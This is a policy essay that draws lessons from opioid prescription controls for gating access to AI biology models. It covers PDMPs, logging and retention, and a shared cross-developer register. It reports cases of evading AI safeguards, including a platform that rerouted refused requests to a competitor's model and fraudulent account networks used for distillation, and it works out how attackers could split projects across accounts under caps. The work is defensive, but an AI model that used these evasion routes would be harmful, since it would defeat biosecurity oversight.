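A developer could also lengthen grants for users who have behaved well, much as methadone clinics allow such patients more take-home doses. A new laboratory might start with one task at a time, move to a month's work after several logs showed no problems, and return to single tasks if something looked wrong. This would concentrate review on the users the developer knows least about and reward laboratories for keeping accurate records.

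Time alone is weak evidence of trustworthiness. Someone planning an attack can do ordinary vaccine research for 31 days, and an AI developer mostly sees users' prompts, whereas a methadone clinic sees its patients in person. An account with a good record is also more valuable to steal, because the thief would inherit its longer authorization. Tying authorization tokens to a hardware key would reduce that risk.

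The safest version would let trusted users do more of the same work but not give them a wider range of capabilities. A laboratory with a year of clean logs on protein stability could get a six-month grant to continue that work. If it then asked for a tool that predicts how a virus escapes immunity, it would start again with one task and a full review.

A developer will find it much harder than SAMHSA did to learn whether longer grants are safe. Methadone was involved in thousands of deaths over the study period, and researchers still can't rule out that longer take-home supplies substantially raised or lowered that number. Biological attacks are so rare that years without one would be little evidence of whether a six-month grant was too long. The developer would have to measure something more common, such as how often reviewers catch harmful test requests planted by its own staff.

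A developer could measure the burden on honest users much more easily by choosing at random which established laboratories get longer grants of access, then comparing the two groups' requests, usage and abandoned projects. SAMHSA relaxed its take-home rules during the pandemic, so researchers have had great trouble separating the policy's effects from those of everything else that happened in spring 2020.

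## Monitoring databases

A refill limit works only if someone can tell what a patient has already received. Prescription drug monitoring programs (PDMPs) are state databases that combine pharmacies' records of the controlled drugs they dispense.

AI developers have no such database. If a scientist uses up a permission at OpenAI, Anthropic can't see that and might grant the same permission again the next day. Anyone willing to open an account with a second developer could then largely avoid the limits on use.

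### What a PDMP holds

When a pharmacy dispenses a controlled drug, it sends the state a record of the patient, the drug, the quantity, the prescriber and the date. Doctors and pharmacists can then check a patient's records before prescribing or dispensing, and might refuse if the records show several prescribers.

*The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017) reports that some states barred doctors from seeing prescription records even after online databases replaced carbon copies. Others let doctors look up current patients but not prospective ones. Some programs warned doctors about patients who seemed to be misusing opioids, while other states banned such warnings.

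Most states now require pharmacies to report within about a day. That is fast enough to expose a patient who collects prescriptions over several weeks, but a patient who visits two pharmacies in one afternoon may still go undetected at both.

States also used to share few of their records with each other. Most now exchange them through hubs such as PMP InterConnect, run by the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy. PMP InterConnect passes a doctor's query to other states' databases and returns the results, so each state keeps its own records and its own rules about who may see them.

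### Databases that few doctors opened

Most states at first let doctors decide whether to check the database, and few doctors did. In the first year of Florida's program, fewer than one in ten physicians created a login. Rhode Island officials estimated that prescribers used the state's database for only 10% of prescriptions two years after gaining access to it.

Some states then passed "must-access" laws, which require prescribers to check the database before prescribing in at least some circumstances. When New York's law took effect in 2013, the number of registered users grew fourteenfold, and daily queries rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000.

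Buchmueller and Carey used this difference between states to test whether the databases work. Between 2007 and 2013, 17 states started a PDMP without requiring anyone to consult it, and ten introduced must-access laws. The researchers compared changes in opioid use among patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older and disabled people.

The voluntary databases had no detectable effect. Under must-access laws, the share of patients who got opioids from five or more prescribers fell by 8%, and the share who used five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15%. Fewer patients collected a new supply before the last one should have run out. The share with four or more "new patient" appointments in six months, a sign that someone is looking for a willing doctor, fell by 15%. The 2018 journal version has the same main conclusions.

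The laws had no effect on prescriptions for statins or antidepressants, which patients rarely get from many doctors. This makes it less likely that some general change in medical care caused the results.

The laws' effects also depended on when they required a check. Kentucky, New York and three other states required one in all care settings, whether or not the doctor was suspicious, and these laws reduced excessive quantities the most. Nevada, Delaware and Ohio required one only if the doctor already had reason to suspect the patient, which loses much of the database's value because a check could itself have revealed grounds for suspicion. In a study of working-age patients with private insurance, Ukert and Polsky (2023) found that only the broadest laws reduced opioid prescribing after emergency department visits.

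After a state introduced a must-access law, its residents got more of their opioids from out-of-state prescribers, an increase of about a third of a standard deviation. At that time, doctors in neighboring states usually couldn't see the home state's records.

### Information or nuisance

A must-access law gives doctors information, but it also makes them stop, log in and search. Either could reduce prescribing.

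Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2022), in *Hassle Costs versus Information*, separated the effect of the hassle of checking the database from the effect of the information in it. They used Kentucky, whose law requiring checks took effect in July 2012, and studied emergency departments, where patients generally can't choose their doctor and doctors usually know little about their past prescriptions. They divided patients by whether they had filled an opioid prescription in the previous six months. For patients who hadn't, the database contained nothing that should make a doctor more reluctant to prescribe. If doctors prescribed less to them anyway, the hassle of checking was the likely reason.

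Suppose, with invented numbers, that prescribing falls by 2 percentage points among patients who had not recently taken opioids and by 4 points among patients with the same diagnoses who had. The nuisance of checking the database explains 2 points of the fall in each group, and the information it contains explains the other 2 points in the second group. If the groups are the same size, the average fall is 3 points, and nuisance accounts for two-thirds of it.

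Alpert and colleagues attributed 69% of the fall in prescribing to the nuisance of checking the database and 31% to the information it provided. The split depends on the assumption that checking puts doctors off equally for both groups of patients. The 69% could also include some fear of scrutiny, since logging in reminds doctors that the state keeps records. The researchers expect that effect to be small because Kentucky had the database before it required anyone to use it.

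Among patients with no recent opioids, the nuisance of checking the database didn't change prescribing for conditions such as fractures, where opioids are clearly appropriate, but sharply reduced it for conditions such as low back pain, where they aren't. Doctors seem to have put up with the check when they thought the patient needed the drug. Patients with no recent opioids were also less likely to return to an emergency department in the following year, though the researchers had no direct measure of pain.

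New York's triplicate forms had been much less selective, and many patients with seizure disorders lost their benzodiazepines. A doctor treating a broken arm has an obvious reason to spend a few minutes searching the database, but one renewing a long-term prescription may find it easier to let it end, especially if the form could also lead to an investigation.

Inconvenience also discourages people who seldom need what is being controlled. Buchmueller, Carey and Meille (2020), in *How Well Do Doctors Know Their Patients*, compared Kentucky with Indiana and found that many doctors who had prescribed few opioids stopped prescribing them altogether. A doctor who writes two opioid prescriptions a year may not think it worth learning a new system. A laboratory that needs a restricted model once a year could easily stop using it for the same reason.

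### Did fewer people die?

Buchmueller and Carey found slightly fewer opioid poisonings after must-access laws, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Alpert and colleagues list several studies that found fewer overdose deaths when states required checks. They also note that many reviews of PDMP research, including a 2018 review by Fink and colleagues, have called the evidence inconclusive.

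Fink and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of prescription drug monitoring programs (PDMPs). Ten provided weak evidence that PDMPs reduced fatal overdoses, and there was too little research to judge the effect on nonfatal ones. Three of the six studies that examined heroin overdoses found that they rose after a state started a program. In 2021 Bokyung Kim also reported a rise in heroin deaths after must-access laws, which require prescribers to check the database.

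Illegal fentanyl makes later deaths even harder to interpret. Prescription opioids were involved in just over 30% of opioid overdose deaths in 2018. If a law cut those deaths by 10% and changed nothing else, total opioid deaths would fall by only about 3%, and a change in the illegal supply could easily hide that decline.

Researchers also disagree about when each program began, as Horwitz and colleagues documented in 2018. A state might pass its law in 2010, give doctors online access in 2012 and require checks in 2014. Suppose online access reduces some harm by 10%. A researcher who dates the program from 2010 and studies it through 2013 would average two years of no effect with two years of a 10% reduction, and report a 5% reduction. Another who dates it from 2012 would report 10% for the same state.

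So the evidence that required checks reduce visits to many doctors is fairly good, while the evidence on deaths is much weaker.

### Risk scores and police access

A long prescription history takes time to read, so many states use software that reduces it to a few scores. NarxCare, sold by Bamboo Health, gives each patient scores from 000 to 999 for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, along with a score for the risk of overdose. More prescribers, more pharmacies and larger amounts generally raise the scores. The company keeps the full formula private, so a patient who gets a high score may not be able to find out why.

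In 2021 *Wired* described a patient whose doctor dropped her after she received a high score. She came to suspect that her score was high because pharmacies had recorded her dogs' medicine under her name. A cancer patient who sees several specialists can also look like someone going from doctor to doctor to get drugs. A doctor might notice these explanations when reading the full history, but can't see them in the score.

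Oregon law required a court order before the police could search its monitoring database, but the DEA demanded records with subpoenas that no judge had approved. A federal judge ruled in 2014 that the agency needed a warrant. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2017 because federal law overrode Oregon's requirement, so patients had relied on a privacy protection that the state could not guarantee.

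### What AI developers log

OpenAI and Anthropic keep records of how business customers use their models, usually for about a month. OpenAI stores logs of API use for up to 30 days by default. The logs may contain prompts, answers and the results of automated checks. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, which keeps their prompts and answers out of these logs. OpenAI can withdraw that option for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

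Anthropic has stricter rules for what it calls covered models, which include every version of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default, according to its *Covered Models*, and then deletes them unless there is a safety investigation or a legal duty to keep them.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the rule exists because some misuse shows up only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Automated systems look for such patterns. Anthropic's staff can't normally read the conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers may read them for reasons such as a safety flag. A tamper-proof log records each time they do.

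Thirty days is a short time to keep conversations about biology. A pharmacy must keep Schedule II prescriptions for at least two years. If a scientist spread a harmful project over six months without triggering a flag, the developer would have only the last month's conversations when it became suspicious.

A developer could delete a conversation after 30 days and keep a record of the permission used for years. A record such as "One protein design task, 200 designs, completed June 3" reveals far less than the conversation that produced the designs, so keeping it longer would not raise the same privacy concerns.

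### Logs that the customer keeps

Banks, hospitals and law firms objected to leaving a month of confidential work with Anthropic. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the company's response, a system it designed with more than 100 customers. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software still searches a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. It sends warnings directly to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to review them.

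According to the company's terms in late November, the system was still due to roll out in phases. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable for internal work with zero data retention.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works in a similar way but sends more information to the developer. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal.

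| Arrangement | Who stores prompts and answers | Who receives a warning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI with the customer's encryption keys | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity |
| Anthropic covered models, default | Anthropic or the cloud platform | Anthropic |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account, if it chooses | The customer |

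These arrangements suit a bank worried about a stolen password, since the bank wants to stop the thief as much as the developer does. They work less well if the customer is a small laboratory and its head is the one misusing the model, because the warning may go to that person. Drug control avoided this problem by having pharmacies report to the state. A developer could avoid it by requiring laboratories with restricted biology access to direct warnings to someone outside the research group, such as the university's biosafety officer.

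### What one developer couldn't stop

In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to its models from countries where it doesn't offer service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the platform's developers built a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Some of the research could have made viruses more dangerous, but it could also have helped with vaccines, and Anthropic doesn't assert that the scientists meant harm.

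Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered under new identities.

A shared record could have shown the competitor that Anthropic had refused those requests, but only if both companies could recognize the user. The user could have evaded the record by taking a new identity with no history. The case therefore supports strong identity checks even more than it supports sharing records. Another account in the same report belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a record attached to that account would have mixed their work together.

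### What developers share in 2026

As of early December 2026, no published agreement appears to let developers see each other's grants of access to restricted models. The nearest thing is a voluntary agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, signed in March 2025. In Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, the participants are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share three kinds of information:

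- weaknesses in models, such as ways to get around their safeguards
- threats, such as likely attackers and the methods they use
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons

The companies may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their defenses. The Forum also had to design the exchange to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell each other.

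A warning about a known attacker would fit the second category, but a note that an ordinary vaccine researcher had used all 200 approved designs wouldn't fit any of them. Including such notes would extend the exchange from threats to ordinary customers, which would raise more serious privacy and competition problems.

Members have already exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) under the agreement, and the Forum plans to try sharing with other developers, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) reports that in April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced that they would also use the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models. By September the three companies were discussing an industry standards body, according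 to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Such a body could run a shared record, but nothing in these reports suggests that the companies plan one.

*Know Your Scientist* proposes a simpler measure, a shared list of people and institutions that have lost access for misuse. This would stop someone from moving to another platform after getting caught. But someone who hasn't been caught could still get 200 designs from each of three developers, 600 in total.

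### Counting across developers

Three developers can enforce a combined limit of 200 designs only if they all subtract from the same total. Daily reports, like those pharmacies send, would be much too slow, because an AI agent could send requests to all three developers within a second, and each would see an unused allowance.

The developer would instead need to query a shared register before releasing any designs. The register would reserve the designs and confirm the new balance in one step, as a single developer's server does with a token. If the developer then failed to deliver, it could return the unused designs to the balance.

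This would also solve the problem that made voluntary PDMPs ineffective. A developer could make its software check the register automatically and run the restricted tool only after confirmation, so nobody would have to remember to check.

But an automatic check would also remove the nuisance of checking, which accounted for most of the effect in Kentucky, so any remaining effect would have to come from the information itself. The information should have a larger effect than it did in Kentucky, because software can refuse every request over the limit, while a doctor can see a worrying history and prescribe anyway. The check would still not stop someone who stayed within the limit.

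### One person, one unit

The register has to link the records of a scientist who uses OpenAI through a company and Anthropic through a university. The project pseudonyms described earlier wouldn't be enough, because each institution would issue its own. An independent registrar could check each person's identity once and issue a code that all participating developers accept. The developers would see the code, but only the registrar would know whose it was.

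Developers also need common units. Doctors can add up different opioids by converting them to the equivalent amount of morphine, with 10 milligrams of oxycodone counting as 15 of morphine. Nobody has such a unit for AI models, so one company might count queries and another protein designs. One design from a strong model could also be worth a hundred from a weak one.

It would be simpler to count approved tasks in a few agreed categories, such as improving a protein's stability or predicting how a virus escapes immunity. NTI recommends transparent and consistently applied criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user, and the developers would need to classify tasks just as consistently. Otherwise a scientist refused by one developer could apply to another under a different category.

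### Mistakes that spread

A shared record can also spread one developer's mistake to the others. Suppose three developers each have an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging an honest scientist. If they don't share their decisions, the chance that all three exclude the scientist is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. If each also excludes anyone flagged by the others, the chance rises to 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%.

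Such mistakes are likely in biology. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic told Volz that it couldn't determine whether the research it had stopped was legitimate, and that it chose caution because missing a real threat could be so harmful. That choice may be reasonable for one company's own service, but it would be much more serious if it also cut a scientist off from every other model.

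The register should therefore record facts, such as how many tasks a developer approved and how many the scientist has used, and leave out risk scores. A developer that suspends someone for misuse should give a reason that a reviewer elsewhere can examine, and other developers should make their own decisions. Scientists should be able to see their own records, correct errors and appeal to someone who doesn't work for the developer that made the complaint. Suspensions should expire unless someone renews them, so that an old mistake doesn't restrict a scientist's access for a whole career.

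### Keeping research out of the record

Many scientists would worry more about revealing their ideas than their names. A competitor who learned that a laboratory had started working on a particular protein could guess the laboratory's next paper or patent.

Hashing the protein's sequence wouldn't fully protect it. A hash can't easily be reversed, but someone could hash every known viral protein and look for a match. An ordinary computer could check 100,000 candidates this way in less than a second. A secret key held by the registrar would stop outsiders from doing this, but not the registrar. A scientist could also avoid a match by changing one letter of the sequence.

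To enforce a limit, the register needs only the person's code, the category of work, the number of uses and the dates, not the sequence. The developer that approves the task can keep the detailed purpose to itself. Other developers could see whether enough of the allowance remains, but not which company approved the earlier uses. This would also make it harder for them to use the register to find a rival's customers.

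This privacy would make it hard to detect a project spread across several developers if each part looked harmless on its own. If a reviewer had grounds for concern, the registrar could ask the developers involved to compare their logs, with a record of who asked and why. Logs deleted after 30 days would often be gone by then.

Police and intelligence agencies would probably want access to the register too. The developers could promise to require a warrant, but Oregon's experience suggests that a federal subpoena might override that promise. Leaving unpublished research out of the register would protect scientists better than restricting who may read the register.

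Even a well-designed register would cover only the developers that joined. The six companies in the Forum's agreement make many of the strongest general models, but universities and smaller companies make many specialized biology tools. A scientist who had reached a limit could go to a developer outside the register just as easily as opioid patients in must-access states went to prescribers across the state line.

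## Diversion

A shared register can stop someone from getting the same permission twice, but it doesn't control what happens to the tablets after a pharmacist dispenses them. Most diversion starts after that point, with a drug that one doctor routinely prescribed to one patient.

### Where misused painkillers come from

SAMHSA's National Survey on Drug Use and Health asks people who misused a prescription drug in the past year where they got it the last time. Misuse means taking the drug in any way a doctor did not direct, so it includes taking too much of one's own prescription. SAMHSA's *2024 NSDUH Detailed Tables* give the answers for about 7.4 million people who misused painkillers and for a smaller group who misused prescription stimulants:

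| Source at the most recent misuse | Painkillers | Stimulants |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription from one doctor | 40.5% | 21.7% |
| Prescriptions from several doctors | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Theft from a doctor's office, clinic, hospital or pharmacy | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Friend or relative, for free | 31.3% | 52.6% |
| Friend or relative, bought | 6.9% | 13.2% |
| Friend or relative, taken without asking | 4.0% | 3.3% |
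| Drug dealer or other stranger | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| Some other way | 6.4% | 3.1% |

SAMHSA also asked people who got free painkillers where the friend or relative had obtained them, and 86.7% named a single doctor. Gifts of pills prescribed by one doctor therefore account for about 27% of all cases (0.313 × 0.867). In another 40.5%, people misused their own prescription from one doctor. Together, these make up about 68% of cases in which the pills came from one doctor's prescription, either directly or through one other person.

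The Schedule II ban on refills covers these stimulants, yet 69% of the people who misused them got them from friends or relatives. The ban requires patients to get a new prescription for each supply, but it does not prevent them from sharing medication they already have.

These figures are counts of people rather than pills, so someone who once took a leftover tablet from a parent's cabinet counts as much as someone who takes ten a day. The survey covers only civilians living outside institutions such as prisons, according to SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases*, so it probably misses some of the heaviest users.

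### How much doctor shoppers obtain

Pharmacy records can be used to count drugs instead of people. McDonald and Carlson (2013), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by “Doctor Shoppers”*, used 146.1 million opioid prescriptions from 2008 to estimate how much of the drugs went to doctor shoppers, meaning patients who get the same kind of drug from several doctors who don't know about each other. The records came from 76% of US retail pharmacies, according to Abt Global's *Estimating the Prevalence of Doctor Shopping for Prescription Drugs*. The researchers used a statistical method to identify patients with extreme purchases, and presumed they were doctor shoppers.

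They made up 0.7% of buyers, and each obtained an average of 32 opioid prescriptions from 10 prescribers in the year. At that rate, their 4.3 million prescriptions imply about 134,000 people. Drug Policy Facts, which quotes the paper, gives their share as 1.9% of all opioid prescriptions and 4.0% of the total amount, which is nearly six times as much per person as the average buyer obtained.

If a check had blocked all of those purchases, 96% of the opioids would still have been dispensed. Some of the 134,000 may have been very ill patients with several specialists, while a patient who used three doctors might have gone undetected. The figures also date from before most states required doctors to consult a monitoring database, so the share of opioids bought this way is probably lower now.

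It isn't clear how much of this supply reached other people. The group bought an average of the equivalent of 109 milligrams of morphine per person per day. That is a high dose, but a long-term user could take all of it.

Doctor shopping gets a lot of attention partly because it leaves a clear trail in pharmacy records, while giving six tablets to a cousin leaves none. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by concentrating on duplicate applications because its software can count them.

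### When the issuer is the problem

A pill mill is a clinic or pharmacy that supplies controlled drugs for money with little or no medical reason. Its paperwork can be entirely valid, with a registered doctor, a real signature and a real patient. Each prescription can be filled only once, but the patient pays for another one the next month.

Federal rules make a prescription's validity depend on its purpose. eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription* requires a doctor to write it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice. An order written outside the usual course of treatment or legitimate research does not count as a prescription, even if a doctor really signed it. The pharmacist has a "corresponding responsibility" and so also has a reason to check more than the signature.

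The pharmacist may also be better placed to notice a pill mill. A single prescription from one looks like any other, but it is suspicious when thirty customers arrive from the same clinic in a day with the same prescription.

Punishing the prescriber is harder, because doctors disagree about treatment and a bad decision isn't necessarily a crime. According to publicdefenders.us, Xiulu Ruan, a licensed doctor, was sentenced to more than 20 years in prison after jurors heard that they could convict him if his prescriptions fell outside an objective standard of medical practice. Under that standard, a doctor who sincerely believed a treatment was proper could still go to prison.

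The Supreme Court rejected that approach in June 2022. SCOTUSblog's *Ruan v. United States* reports the holding that the law's words "knowingly or intentionally" also apply to whether the prescription was authorized. Once a doctor produces evidence of authorization, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the doctor knew the prescription was unauthorized or intended it to be. All nine justices agreed to set aside the lower court's judgment, and the Court sent the case back without declaring Ruan innocent.

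The ruling protects honest doctors who try unusual treatments. SCOTUSblog described it as a relief to those who feared that a different outcome would discourage doctors from treating pain. In the law review article *Ruan v. United States*, Dineen Gillespie calls the ruling narrow but important because it limits how far federal law enforcement can intrude into medical care. The ruling also makes criminal law a poor tool against a prescriber who is merely careless.

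The equivalent in AI would be a university biosafety committee that approves whatever its colleagues ask for. If the law treated reviewers as it treats doctors under *Ruan*, a reviewer who approved a request with a plausible cover story would face little risk of prosecution. That seems right, since reviewers who risked prison for honest mistakes would refuse a lot of useful research.

A developer can instead stop a bad committee by refusing to accept its approvals, much as the DEA can revoke a registration without a criminal trial. The developer would have a record of every approval and could look for committees that never refuse anything, decide in seconds, or often approve work that later strays from its stated purpose. It could also include outside committees when it plants harmful test requests to see whether reviewers catch them.

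But a developer that wants to sell more access may not check very carefully. Unlike a pharmacist, it appears to have no legal duty to question an approval from a customer's own committee.

### The same routes for models

Each way of diverting a drug has a rough counterpart for a restricted model, and per-use authorization helps against some much more than others.

| Drugs | Models | What a per-use permission changes |
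|---|---|---|
| A friend gives away tablets | A scientist lets a colleague use an account | The colleague's uses come out of the scientist's allowance |
| A relative takes tablets | A thief uses a stolen password or key | The thief gets only the remaining uses, and the owner may notice |
| A patient misuses a prescription | An approved insider works on something else | Very little, unless someone compares the log with the stated purpose |
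| A dealer sells tablets | A reseller sells access through its own accounts | The reseller needs new approvals as customers use up the old ones |
| A patient visits several doctors | One person runs several accounts | Each account has a limit, but the total may not |
| A pill mill sells prescriptions | A reviewer approves anything | Nothing, until someone checks the reviewer |

An owner with standing access loses nothing by lending out the account. If the account is limited to 20 uses, a colleague who takes 8 leaves the owner with 12, which gives the owner a reason to refuse. The drug survey suggests that this reason is often too weak, because people give away tablets even though it leaves them with fewer. It would be weaker still if scientists padded their requests and had spare uses at the end of every project.

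A limit also makes theft easier to detect. A scientist with unlimited access has no reason to notice 12 extra requests, but one who finds 12 of 20 uses missing will probably complain. The developer could make this more likely by showing the number of uses left each time someone uses the model.

The hardest case is the insider, an approved scientist with a real post and a project that looks legitimate. The equivalent in drug control is the patient who misuses a prescription from one doctor, the largest single source of misused painkillers in SAMHSA's survey. We can't infer from this how common such scientists are, since many people misuse painkillers because they are in pain or addicted, and nothing similar pushes an approved biologist toward building a weapon.

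No developer appears to have published a breakdown of model misuse by route. The best evidence of scale concerns fraudulent accounts and resale.

### Twenty-four thousand accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying its models through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

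Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. These proxy services spread requests over many accounts, and when Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and hid the copying among requests from unrelated customers.

The individual requests often looked harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which any business might send. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking across accounts for repeated prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A reviewer who saw only one request from one account would have had almost no evidence of a campaign.

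Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which it identified as the most common routes for setting up fraudulent accounts. A scheme for restricted biology models would be meant to admit many of the same kinds of users. Fraudsters target programs with easy checks or valuable privileges, and a program for researchers could have both.

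However, these were not vetted biology accounts, and the three companies mainly wanted Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and using tools. The episode shows how many accounts a determined organization can get when each one is easy to open. It is much weaker evidence of how many fake vaccine laboratories could pass a review of their research, staff and security.

### The arithmetic of caps

If a harmful project needs 200 outputs and each account may obtain 20, ten accounts are enough. In general, a project that needs N outputs under a cap of c per account takes N/c accounts, rounded up. Buyers of pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine used to make illegal methamphetamine, get around purchase limits in the same way, by splitting purchases among several people.

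Caps do far more against bulk copying. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's report averaged about 670 exchanges each. With a cap of 20 per account, the same 16 million exchanges would have required 800,000 accounts. But a network of 20,000 accounts could still have obtained 400,000 outputs, enough for 2,000 projects of 200 outputs each.

So a cap that would seriously hinder a company trying to copy a model might barely slow down someone with a small biological project, which is the kind of use a per-use scheme for biology most needs to stop.

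The cap can still help by forcing the attacker to use more accounts, each of which might be caught. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each fraudulent account has an independent 5% chance of getting caught. With ten accounts, the chance that the developer catches at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the cap falls to 5 outputs per account, the attacker needs 40 accounts, and the chance rises to about 87%.

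Catching one account is useful only if it leads to the attacker's other accounts. If an attacker who needs 10 working accounts can replace any that are caught, a 5% detection rate means opening about 10.5 accounts on average instead of 10, assuming the developer catches each bad account before it produces anything. To do better, investigators have to connect the accounts, for example through a shared payment card or requests that continue one another's work. They can't do that if every account is anonymous or if the developer has deleted the logs.

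Vetting forces an attacker to submit more applications for each account. If only one fake application in ten succeeds, an attacker needs about 100 applications to get ten accounts. A developer that keeps the 90 refused applications and compares them might notice the same laboratory address or the same paragraph about vaccine stability. If the developer discards them, it loses this evidence and the attacker can keep applying with less risk of being caught.

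Checking identities in person would be stronger again, because the attacker would then have to recruit ten real people, any of whom might talk.

A flat cap of 20 outputs would stop an honest project that needs 200, while an attacker who wants 200 could open ten accounts. The issuer therefore has to approve larger amounts for projects that justify them. An attacker could then invent either one convincing project that needs 200 outputs or ten modest ones that need 20 each. If reviewers examine only large requests closely, the small ones will be easier to get approved, so reviewers should also check a sample of those.

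### A pill is gone, but an answer stays

Under per-use authorization, a scientist needs a new permission for each request to the model, but sharing the model's output doesn't use it up. A scientist who sends 20 designs to 20 friends still has all 20, and so does each friend, whereas a patient who gives 20 tablets to 20 friends has none left, and each friend has only one.

Some kinds of diversion are easier with AI results than with drugs, because someone can copy a file without removing the original, whereas stolen tablets are missing from the bottle. When a project ends, the server can cancel a scientist's unused runs, but it can't recall results it has already produced. Those may stay on a shared drive for years after everyone who understood their risk has left.

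A developer could keep a hash of each output. If a dangerous design later turned up, the developer could trace it to the permission under which it was released. But this would work only for exact copies, and only after the leak.

How much copying weakens the limit depends on whether one person's answer is useful to someone else.

### General know-how

A general explanation of how to make a laboratory technique more reliable is about as useful to later readers as to the first. Once one person posts it online, anyone can get it without a permission, regardless of the limits on their own account.

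Suppose 1,000 scientists each receive one use and ask for the same explanation, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Giving each scientist ten uses would hardly change this if every request were for that same explanation. Cutting the number of scientists to 100 would reduce the chance to about 10%.

For this kind of information, the developer should decide whether to release it at all, and to how many people. It should treat approval almost like publication to a small audience. A limit may slow down someone who needs dozens of separate explanations, but only until another user collects them and passes them on.

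### Results that fit one case

Some answers are useful mainly to the person who asked. An explanation of why a scientist's experiment failed depends on the details of that experiment, and a design that makes one protein more stable usually won't work for an unrelated protein. Anyone with a different problem needs a new run of the model, and therefore a new authorization.

A per-use limit can still constrain a user here, especially when most attempts fail. Suppose each new design has an independent 1% chance of working. With 20 designs, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 200 designs, it is about 87%. A limit of 20 therefore greatly reduces the chance of success, provided the user can't get another 180 designs through nine more accounts.

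The limit is tighter when the work is done in rounds. A scientist tests the first batch in the laboratory and uses the results to ask for a better one. Nobody can buy the second batch in advance or copy it from a stranger, because it depends on results that don't exist yet. Each round also gives the reviewer something new to examine before approving the next.

Specific results can add up to something general. If only 30 proteins mattered for some harmful purpose, people who shared one result for each would soon have a complete collection, and the per-use limit would be useless. The limit lasts longer when there are a great many possible cases or when the cases keep changing.

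Distillation goes further, because a model trained on enough specific answers can produce new ones for cases nobody asked about. No server counts the copied model's uses, and Anthropic warns that such models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. At 20 outputs per account, even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have required 7,500 accounts, which would be very hard to get if each needed a credible biology project. But DeepSeek wanted broad reasoning skills. Copying one narrow biological function might take far fewer answers, and nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how many.

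Many answers mix the two kinds of information. A chatbot that proposes a change to a protein may also explain the principle behind it, which other people can apply to other proteins. A developer could make a restricted tool return only the design, so that each use revealed less worth copying. But this would also hinder honest scientists, who often need to know why a design should work before they spend a month testing it.

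Per-use limits fit specialized design tools better than chatbots. A design tool usually returns a result for one input, while a long conversation with a chatbot can produce a small textbook under a single permission, and the user can share it with anyone.

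## Substitution

A person who reaches a limit, fails a review or gets tired of the paperwork can look for another source. This substitution can undo much of what a control achieves. US drug policy offers several well-studied examples, including Purdue's 2010 redesign of its OxyContin tablets.

### A tablet that was hard to crush

In April 2010 the FDA approved a version of OxyContin that turned gummy when crushed, which made it much harder to snort or inject. Purdue stopped shipping the old tablets on August 5 and began shipping the new ones four days later, without telling the public. The price stayed about the same, and patients who swallowed their tablets whole got the same pain relief as before.

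The change was better targeted than most drug controls, because it made OxyContin less useful to people who misused it in the most dangerous ways and barely affected anyone else. Reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Over the same years, US heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after changing little over the previous decade.

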